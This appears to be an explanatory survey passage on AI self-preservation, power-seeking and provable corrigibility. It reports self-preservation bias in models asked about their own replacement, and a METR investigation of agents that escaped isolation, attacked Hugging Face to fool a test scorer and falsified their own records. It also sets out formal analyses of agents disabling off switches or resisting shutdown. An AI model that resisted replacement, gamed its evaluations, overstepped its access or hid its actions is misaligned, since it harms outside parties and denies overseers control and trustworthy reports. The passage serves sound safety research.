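Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, look for self-preservation in a model's judgement instead of its actions. They show a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one that might replace it, and ask whether to make the switch. The candidate scores higher on average, by at most five percentage points. The model answers twice, once in the role of the system in use and once as the candidate.

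A model might reasonably think that a gain of one point isn't worth the trouble of switching, but it should think so in both roles. The self-preservation rate counts the reversals:

SPR = (scenarios where the model favours keeping the old system when it plays that system, but favours replacing it when it plays the candidate) / (all scenarios)

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had a rate above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning had the highest, 77.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3% and its successor 61.3%, so newer models are not reliably better.

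The reversals are not random. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce each of the four possible pairs of answers equally often, so it would score 25%. But it would argue against its own role just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this almost never happens.

The models' answers could still come from playing a role, as a lawyer argues for whichever client she is given without fearing for her life. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues asked each model to judge the same scenarios as an outsider. When playing the candidate, the models gave mostly the same answers as when they judged as outsiders, but the models with the highest rates answered differently when playing the system in use. The bias therefore lies mainly in resisting replacement. A model may still have learned from fiction that an AI facing replacement talks this way.

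It is also unclear what the model would gain by surviving. Its job is to advise a company, and the better system would serve the company better. Bostrom expects a software agent to care less about its own survival than about whether its goals continue to be pursued, so an agent whose final goal was the company's success should recommend its replacement. A high score is better explained by a habit of favouring itself than by instrumental reasoning.

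Instructions to accept replacement lowered the rates substantially. When Migliarini and colleagues gave this instruction to one version of Qwen3-30B, its rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%, and in the version trained to reason at length, the rate fell from 33.2% to 3.2%. More reasoning generally reduced the bias, either because it helps a model detect the inconsistency or because it helps the model detect the test. The reasoning version's rate also fell to 19.7% when the researchers announced an evaluation, but its baseline varied so much between runs that this drop could be due to chance.

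A low score doesn't always reflect good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used real test results and let models answer under their own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly any rival, including one with worse results.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In all these experiments, the shutdown scripts, budgets and executives were part of the researchers' test setups. But in July 2026, some of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The independent evaluator METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to find out why.

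According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. Their position resembled the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices*, except that these agents could do real damage.

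METR concludes that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They could already produce the answer the test asked for, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

Ambiguous instructions don't explain the attack well, because the agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. They were literally gaming a test, since their goal was a passing score. But their behaviour was no less instrumental for that, because most of what they gathered along the way, such as access, computing power and knowledge of the scorer, would have been useful to an agent with almost any other goal.

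Self-preservation is harder to find. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Several of them believed they had already spoiled their attempt and had little to lose, but METR also describes a general inclination to help their peers. An agent concerned only with its own score would not give up a real chance of passing for a stranger, so the agents seem to have had motives beyond their own tasks.

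Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours and were active when the attack began, over 90% joined in. That proportion is alarming, but these agents were already cooperating on ways to cheat, and they were a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had launched. The figure is evidence of how agents behave in such a group, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to end up in one.

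The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found that they showed clear interest in doing so in at least 20% of the transcripts it studied, and made small alterations in about 7%. In the reasoning METR saw, the agents always aimed to deceive the scorer, not people. But investigators rely on the same records, and METR can't rule out that it missed subtler changes.

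METR also could not question the main model involved, and because there was so much material, it relied heavily on AI agents that often make mistakes. Its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### From a count to a bound

A single confirmed case refutes the claim that a system never does something. After July 2026, nobody can assume that agents like OpenAI's will stay within their task when they cannot complete it honestly. The experiments also show that conditions such as a blocked route or an unclear priority make this behaviour more likely, and developers can address these conditions.

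A clean record supports much less. GPT-5.5 took no shortcut in 168 runs. If it had a probability p of taking one in each run, and the runs were independent, the probability of seeing none would be

(1 − p)¹⁶⁸

This is about 5% when p is 1.8%. The record is therefore good evidence that the true rate on these tasks is below about 1.8%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 1.8%, a million runs would contain about 18,000 shortcuts. The bound applies only to the same model on the same seven tasks under the same mix of conditions.

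A bound on GPT-5.5's rate of misbehaviour does not extend to a more capable successor. A successor that is better at hacking will find shortcuts that GPT-5.5 would have missed, and one that is better at recognising tests may misbehave only in real work. The successor might equally be more careful, as the models that reasoned longer were in the role-swapping test. Even without the formal limits on inferring safety from behaviour, bounding the successor's rate would require a reason to think that it will act like GPT-5.5 where it matters, and more runs of GPT-5.5 can't provide one.

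## What "at human expense" has to mean in a proof

A bound on what an agent values protects people only if it rules out harm to them, but the theorems about power don't model people. A proof that an agent won't gain power at human expense needs a model that includes people and a definition of what counts as an expense. Proposed definitions range from a measure of everything people value to the narrow requirement that an agent accept shutdown.

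### Human welfare as a number

The most direct definition gives each state of the world a number, U, for how good it is for people, and counts an agent as harmful if it lowers U. But people care about many things, and any written formula for U will leave some out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how harmful it can be for an agent to optimise the incomplete formula.

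In the model, people value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The agent's objective includes fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another.

Suppose a town values parcel deliveries, p, and clean air, a. Its resources allow any combination with p + a ≤ 20, and the value to the town is U = p × a. An agent's only objective is to maximize p.

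| Deliveries p | Clean air a | Value to the town U |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

At first the agent helps the town. Beyond 10 deliveries it does more harm than good, but its objective gives it no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level in that state. If any clean air were left, the agent could exchange some of it for more deliveries, so it would not have settled.

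This isn't always bad for people. If clean air could never fall below 5, the agent would stop at 15 × 5 = 75, which is better than the 64 it started with. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. For every level u, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Then an agent that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will push U below any given level, as long as a missing attribute can fall low enough. For example, if the town's utility is the logarithm of p × a, it falls without limit as the air runs out.

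The compactness condition fails if people will always trade one good for the other at the same rate. With U = p + a, every state that uses all the resources is worth 20, so the agent does no damage by swapping air for deliveries.

The theorem assumes a fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections to the objective can make the agent useful, provided it doesn't stop people from making them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works on a different remedy, limiting how hard the agent optimises.

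A specification can be incomplete in the same way as an objective. If it omits clean air, a valid proof that deliveries never fall is still valid when the agent makes the town unliveable.

### No incentive to control people

A less ambitious specification names one thing that an agent should have no reason to influence, such as a person's opinions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise with causal diagrams. Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns utility from her clicks:

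`posts → opinions → clicks`
`posts → clicks`

Each arrow stands for a direct effect. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its choice of action matters to its utility through X alone. In symbols, this is the case if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U is now the agent's utility rather than people's. U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value that some other action d would have given it, while everything else followed from the agent's actual action.

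Suppose calm posts leave the user calm and angry posts make her angry, with these numbers of clicks:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 5 | 6 |
| Angry posts | 4 | 8 |

The best policy is to show angry posts, which earns 8 clicks. If the system kept showing angry posts but the user had the opinions that calm posts would have given her, it would earn 4 clicks. Because the totals differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

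Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the agent's utility. This is useful because the arrows alone can rule out an incentive, whatever the numbers are. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Her new opinions then have no effect on the system's utility. In the example, the system would score 5 for calm posts and 4 for angry ones, so it would show calm posts.

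But the definition ignores side effects, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Suppose the user, while still calm, would click on angry posts 6 times instead of 4. The redesigned system would show her angry posts and she would become angry, even though it gained nothing from her anger. Her opinions would change despite a correct proof that the system had no incentive to change them.

### Harm on purpose

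Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use similar diagrams to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he could get the insurance money without a fire, he would leave the garage standing, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

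People often act for several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if they were guaranteed anyway. In Alice's case, that set contains all three of her reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

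The definition of intention covers instrumental goals. A robot that resists shutdown to fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if it were certain to stay on anyway. Researchers can test for intention in this sense by changing what an action achieves, much as *Instrumental Choices* compared shortcuts that helped an agent with shortcuts that didn't.

The paperclip maximiser is a harder case. If it kills people to stop them from interfering with it, it intends to get rid of them. If it builds factories on all the farmland and people starve, their deaths are unintended, like the loss of Alice's car. A proof that it never intends to kill anyone would rule out the killings but not the starvation.

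Lawyers have a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. It would cover the famine, but also every minor loss an agent could foresee. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. Their definition also depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that doesn't know it is poisoning a river does not intend to poison it.

### Low impact

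Another approach is to limit side effects directly, without listing them. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a method that penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve the i-th of these auxiliary goals after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

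PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the ordinary reward, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and SCALE(s) adjusts for the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals.

Suppose a factory robot earns 10 for a short route, on which it will spill a can of paint, and 9 for a longer route with no side effects. One auxiliary goal is to keep the floor clean, and the spill lowers how well the robot can achieve it from 8 to 2. Another is to stack boxes, which the spill doesn't affect, so the penalty is 8 − 2 = 6. If the scale is 1 and λ is 0.5, the short route is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot takes the long one. If λ is 0.1, the short route is worth 9.4, so the robot takes it and spills the paint.

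The auxiliary goals need not relate to what people want. In simple simulated worlds, agents avoided side effects even when their auxiliary goals were random. Turner hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the right one once its designers work out what it is. The method also discourages agents from gaining power, because it penalizes increases in their ability to pursue the auxiliary goals as well as decreases. An administrator's password would help with nearly every auxiliary goal, so obtaining one incurs a large penalty.

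However, the method measures what the agent can do, which can stay the same while people's abilities change. Suppose an agent locks a woman out of her own files but can let her back in at any time. It can still achieve the goal "she has access" almost as well as before, so the penalty is close to zero. The method can also penalize actions that help people. Inventing a cheap vaccine would greatly change what the agent could achieve, so the penalty would be large.

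According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target and no formal guarantee about how often the agent will miss that target. The paper's method adjusts λ while the agent runs and bounds the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. Turner's dissertation, which develops attainable utility preservation, does not claim to reliably prevent AI agents from seeking power.

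### Corrigibility

The woman who lost her files could at least complain to someone able to turn the agent off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expect programmers to make mistakes when they specify an agent's goals, and want an agent that lets them fix those mistakes. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it and any agents it creates.

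Soares and colleagues study the simplest form of correction, a shutdown button. Let Uₙ be the programmers' possibly flawed attempt to state the agent's task. They want a utility function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
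4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises Uₙ.

The third is there because an agent that wanted to be off might do something terrible to make people press the button.

The second and third are about incentives, because Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for bad behaviour are enough. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers, but is penalised for "deception", has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that don't fit their definition. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search will probably fail. The same problem affects any definition of harm that an agent has a reason to get round, including the one used in the penalty on side effects.

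Manipulation is also hard to define formally. Soares and colleagues consider an action that has some downside for the agent and makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. Many manipulative actions fit this description, but so do some honest ones. An agent might take extra trouble to ensure that an assistant it has built obeys shutdown commands, and the programmers might then see less need to turn the agent off. An agent proven never to take such actions would avoid useful, honest ones as well as manipulative ones.

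None of the five desiderata refers to anyone's welfare. If a company's owner tells an agent to empty strangers' bank accounts and never presses the button, the agent can rob the strangers and still meet all five.

### Net human benefit

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, connect shutdown with welfare. They call a policy π beneficial if

E^π[U] ≥ 0

U is the human overseer's utility, with 0 as the neutral level. Suppose the overseer is a user who is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from talking to a chatbot, and gets 0 if it shuts down. If the chatbot doesn't interfere with her judgement and stops when she asks, she continues the good conversations and ends the bad ones, so her expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

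Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is beneficial if three conditions hold:

- *Obedience*: the agent, along with any agents it has created, always shuts down when the human asks.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her.
- *Caution*: shutting down the agent has an expected utility of at least 0.

In the proof, the human asks for shutdown and gets it whenever continuing would be worse. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. So her expected utility is at least that of shutdown, which is at least 0.

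Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable. Suppose it takes over a hospital's power supply, and the hospital then loses 5 if the agent is left on and 10 if it is switched off. A vigilant human leaves the agent on and loses 5.

Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers knew this function, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. The conditions also allow some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided the cure helped them more than the manipulation harmed them. Because the definition concerns an average, it also permits rare disasters. For example, an action with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 50 has a positive expected utility of 0.49.

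An agent can be beneficial without being under anyone's control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what is good for her, then does the opposite of what she asks. The chatbot shuts down exactly when it should, but if she really wanted it to obey her, it would fail her every time.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, which means that neither implies the other. In his model, an assistant can ask a human to approve an action, act without asking, or turn itself off. He needs only one example of each property without the other:

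| Assistant | Value of the action | Value of being off | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible but not beneficial | −2 | −1 | It asks honestly, and the human approves without thinking | −2 |
| Beneficial but not corrigible | 0.5 | 0 | It disables the off switch and acts | 0.5 |

In the second example, Nayebi allows any value between 0 and 1 for the action, of which 0.5 is one.

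The corrigible assistant does nothing wrong. A vigilant human would have turned it off, but that would also have led to −1. The other assistant does no damage because, in this example, its action is good in every possible state. A human who didn't know that would have no reason to trust it with the switch disabled.

The proposition does not establish how often one property holds without the other. Nayebi also proves that his corrigible design is beneficial if the human is vigilant and the situation meets the condition of caution. So a proof of corrigibility needs additional assumptions about welfare to give any assurance that people will be better off.

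### Losing fairly

People often disadvantage each other without wronging anyone, as when a baker opens a shop and takes customers from the baker across the road. A definition of harm that forbids this would make an AI system useless for most business, so a good definition has to distinguish fair competition from theft.

Suppose an agent needs 500 more cloud credits to finish a job. It could buy the last 500 available, which another team was about to buy. Or it could move 500 credits out of that team's account without permission, as GLM-5.1 did in *Instrumental Choices*. Either way, the other team is 500 credits short and finishes late.

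| Specification | Buying the last credits | Taking the other team's credits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ends up worse off because of the agent | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Total welfare doesn't fall | Permitted if the agent's team gains more than the other loses | Permitted on the same condition |
| No incentive or direct intention to leave the other team short | Permitted | Permitted |
| No foreseeable loss to anyone | Forbidden | Forbidden |
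| Low impact | Penalised | Penalised, perhaps less |
| Corrigibility | Permitted | Permitted if the agent doesn't hide it |
| Net benefit to the agent's overseer | Permitted if the overseer gains | Permitted if the overseer gains |

Both rules against any loss wrongly forbid the purchase, and so does a low-impact rule if λ is high enough. The rules that permit the purchase also permit the theft. The agent has no incentive to leave the other team short in either case, since credits from anywhere else would serve it equally well. The low-impact rule may even favour theft, because buying credits uses up money that the agent could have spent on other goals, whereas it can return stolen credits until it spends them.

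The two actions differ in whether the other team already owned the credits or only hoped to buy them. A specification could require that the agent never move credits out of an account without the holder's permission. This is practical to prove in a computer system with clear permissions. Elsewhere, the line between competition and wrongdoing depends on words such as "fraud" and "consent", whose meaning courts still debate.

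Humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system obeyed a perfect rule about ownership. Turner imagines thousands of narrow AI systems that compete for people's money and attention as intensely as Facebook competes for attention now, and that people can hardly get rid of. To rule out such a future, a specification would also have to limit how much AI systems may acquire in total, for instance by capping their share of the world's computing power. Under such a cap, buying 500 credits could be a violation because other agents had already bought so many.

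## Proofs that an agent will accept being shut down

A shutdown button lets people stop harm that nobody defined in advance, provided the agent does not interfere with it. Several researchers have tried to prove that a suitably designed agent would not interfere. Some designs make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask. Others remove its preference for running longer, reward it directly for deferring to people, or give it the goal of being shut down.

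### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, which Nayebi credits to Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), a robot is considering an action and a human can turn the robot off. Both want what is best for the human, but the robot is unsure what that is. It can disable the switch and act, turn itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4, and being off is worth 0. Acting has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. The robot doesn't know whether the action is good, but a human who always knows will allow it when it is good and turn the robot off when it isn't. Waiting for her is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits.

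If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate of e in both cases, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 5. At 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. Above 40%, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The robot's own confidence matters just as much. If p is the probability it gives to the action being good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. For a human who errs 5% of the time, this gives:

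| Robot's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The robot stops deferring once it thinks it is less likely than the human to be wrong. If it is certain the action is good, it expects a payoff of 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from waiting, where e is the chance that the human wrongly stops it. Waiting therefore lowers its expected payoff unless the human never makes that mistake, in which case the two payoffs are equal.

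The game guarantees deference only while the robot is uncertain about the right things. If the robot's confidence is justified, bypassing the human is better for her on average. But a robot can also be confident because its designers left something out. A delivery robot that doesn't take clean air into account could be 99% sure that more deliveries are good for the town, and it would disable the switch just when people needed to use it.

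### When each side sees only part

The human in this game knows everything relevant, which is unrealistic if the robot is better informed. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied a partially observable version, in which each side sees only some of the facts. Nayebi reports their finding that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because waiting itself gives the human information.

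Suppose an assistant runs clean-up jobs on a company's files. Half the jobs are routine and gain 1 each. The other half are risky, and each gains 6 if the company's backup works but loses 5 if it doesn't. The backup works half the time. Only the assistant knows which jobs are risky, and it can't tell the human.

If the human can't check the backup either, she approves every request, since the average job gains (1 + 1 + 6 − 5)/4 = 0.75. Asking her doesn't reduce the assistant's gain. If she can check, she refuses requests when the backup is broken, because each is then equally likely to gain 1 or lose 5. If the assistant asks about every job, the average gain is (1 + 0 + 6 + 0)/4 = 1.75. If it asks only about risky jobs and runs routine ones, she knows that any request is risky, and the average rises to (1 + 1 + 6 + 0)/4 = 2.

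The human's better information therefore gives the assistant a reason to bypass her on half its jobs. She gains from this on average, but she loses her veto over the jobs the assistant considers routine. The problem would disappear if the assistant could truthfully tell her which jobs were routine. Nayebi adds such messages to his version of the game.

Other agents can also undermine deference. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are corrigible individually can be incorrigible as a group. Suppose two purchasing agents from rival firms are considering the same deal. Acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, but the deal disappears once either agent takes it. If each expects the other to act at once, waiting is worth nothing, while acting at once gives a half chance at the deal, which is worth 1, so both disable their switches.

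### Thornley's theorem

The off-switch game concerns agents with a particular kind of doubt. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 how agents in general would treat a shutdown button. Thorstad restates the resulting theorem, which makes six assumptions about the agent:

- *Menu-independence*: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
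- *Monotonicity*: it prefers a higher chance of the thing it prefers.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: if it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other.
- *Backward induction*: it predicts what it would choose later, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

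The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4. The probability that the shutdown button gets pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent interferes with it, and 0.9 if the agent tries to press it. The expected value of interfering is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to press it. Swapping the values of on and off reverses the order. With these probabilities, leaving the button alone is never the best choice for an agent that prefers one outcome to the other.

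The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility, so it applies to more agents than the off-switch game does. It predicts, as the convergence thesis does, that any agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will resist shutdown. Unlike the theorems that count goals, it doesn't address how many such agents there are.

### What changes when somebody asks

Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it shows how hard it would be to shut down an AI system before it caused a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it and a conditional preference for dropping it if asked. The theorem is about unconditional preferences, and nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to shut down.

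Thorstad therefore adds a human who can ask the agent to shut down before it chooses. A request from someone who knows the situation is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent if there is no catastrophe and −1,000 if there is one, while being off is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, continuing has an expected value of about 9. If an urgent request raises that probability to 5%, the expected value falls to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and the agent prefers to be off.

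The request can also change which of its own actions the agent cares about. An agent that respects people's wishes may not mind tampering with a button in general, but will mind doing so after someone has asked it to stop. The theorem then doesn't apply, because it assumes the agent is indifferent to attempts to manipulate the button.

Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike tampering with shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that developers need to train that specific aversion only if the agent would otherwise ignore a warning of catastrophe. He compares agents to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. An agent that doesn't always do what we want may likewise be far from ignoring such a warning.

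This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the theorem alone that shutdown will be hard. It does little to support a guarantee, because it assumes that the agent believes the warning and counts the catastrophe as a loss. A paperclip maximiser might fully believe the warning but learn from it only that people are about to interfere. To prove that such an agent would accept shutdown, its designers would have to change its preferences about shutdown or give it new ones.

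### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's remedy is to build agents with incomplete preferences, an assumption his theorem doesn't make. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's agents prefer some runs to others of the same length, but have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

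Indifference would not be enough to stop an agent from interfering with the shutdown button. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run in which it collects three coins and a long run in which it collects five. If we add a sixth coin to the long run, transitivity requires the agent to prefer the long run to the short one, and it again has a reason to interfere. A lack of preference is more stable. For example, someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer or a musician usually won't choose law just because the firm offers one more pound.

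Thorstad describes an attempt to train such agents by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026). The agents move around a small grid and collect coins. The grid has a button that postpones the end of the game, so each agent can affect how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues' reward function encourages agents to choose between the available lengths at random, and to collect as many coins as they can in whatever time results. They measure the randomness of a policy π by

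Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l | π) × log₂ Pr(L = l | π)

where L is the length of the game and the sum runs over the possible lengths l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. A separate score, Usefulness, compares the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

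Thorstad objects that Usefulness leaves out what an agent gives up by not choosing the longer game. He compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, that in either case he would be richer if he hadn't paid his taxes, and that he therefore shouldn't pay them. The man ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail. The neutral agent likewise treats the length of the game as something it can't influence.

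Suppose there is one coin to collect in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100, while a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, yet both get a perfect Usefulness score. The loss in coins grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. As a share of the ordinary agent's total, the loss stays below half with two possible game lengths but can approach nine-tenths with ten. This loss is the *safety tax*, the usefulness lost to a safety measure. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

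Whether it is worth losing the coins depends on what else would stop the agent from resisting shutdown. Thorstad thinks that researchers who overestimate the danger will sacrifice too much. But in this example, the button that postpones the end of the game is harmless. An agent that could extend its run only by defeating its overseers would have to forgo the extra coins to avoid defeating them.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims to construct a version of nearly any goal that accepts changes made through designated channels, without sacrificing performance. The method uses predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent such changes without losing any reward by doing so. As a rough example, suppose a coffee robot judges every plan as though nobody will interrupt it. Fetching coffee might be worth 10,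 while disabling its off switch first would make the plan worth 9 because of the extra work, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But it might also fail to prepare for an interruption when it has good reason to, such as a pan on the stove.

### Five ranked utilities

An agent can also defer to people because its utility function rewards it for doing so. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs a safety layer of this general kind for arbitrarily advanced utility-maximising agents. The layer counteracts their incentive to resist changes to their goals, and the agents also acquire an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", since a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features.

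Nayebi first considers agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single ordinary reward. He shows that no such reward meets all five desiderata of corrigibility in every environment where the agent can turn itself off for a reward of zero, rewrite its own reward to something much larger, and reach disasters that the reward mistakenly scores as good. He therefore scores safety separately from the task. The assistant adds up five weighted terms, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a breach of safety.

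| Term | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or turning itself off | 1 |
| Switch access | 0 if the assistant leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, lower the more it changes it | 0.3 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 0.2 |
| Low impact | 0 if it leaves a range of other goals as achievable as if it had done nothing, down to −1 | 0.1 |
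| Task | Between −B and B | 0.01 |

The low-impact term adapts attainable utility preservation to an assistant that is unsure what state the world is in. Nayebi includes the term partly because a true statement can still mislead. One of the term's auxiliary goals can be to keep the assistant's values and weights unchanged, which discourages the assistant from rewriting them or persuading someone else to do so.

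The proof that the assistant waits compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of not waiting. If B is 1, an assistant that waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.69. One that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly scores −1 + 0.2 + 0.01 = −0.79. The margin is 1.48, so the best policy always waits. The same comparison gives a margin of 0.28 for telling the truth.

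For low impact, the margin depends on the mildest penalty the assistant can incur, which Nayebi writes as c_min. If c_min is −0.5, any penalized side effect lowers the assistant's total score by at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A side effect could improve the task score from −1 to 1, which adds 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 to the total, so the margin is 0.03. If c_min were only −0.05, the mildest penalty would subtract 0.005, and the assistant could raise its total score by causing a small side effect. Nayebi suggests rounding penalties so that none is too small.

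Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this assistant waits for the human no matter how confident it is or how often she errs. It doesn't need to doubt its goal or respect her judgement, because waiting is worth more to it than any task. The drawback is that it will also wait for a human who approves everything.

### How much error the one-step theorem allows

A trained assistant won't have exactly these utilities, and it won't always find the best policy. Nayebi therefore bounds the probability that it fails in a single decision, by acting without approval, turning itself off, lying or having an avoidable impact:

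Pr(failure) ≤ C × ε, where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

The three Δs are the margins for deference, truthfulness and low impact. The total error ε is the utility that the assistant loses through bad planning plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. With the example weights,

C = 1/1.48 + 1/0.28 + 1/0.03 ≈ 37.6

A total error of 0.001 therefore permits a failure rate of up to 3.8%. If failures were independent and happened at that rate, the assistant would have about a 98% chance of failing at least once in 100 decisions. Once the error reaches about 0.027, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the failure rate.

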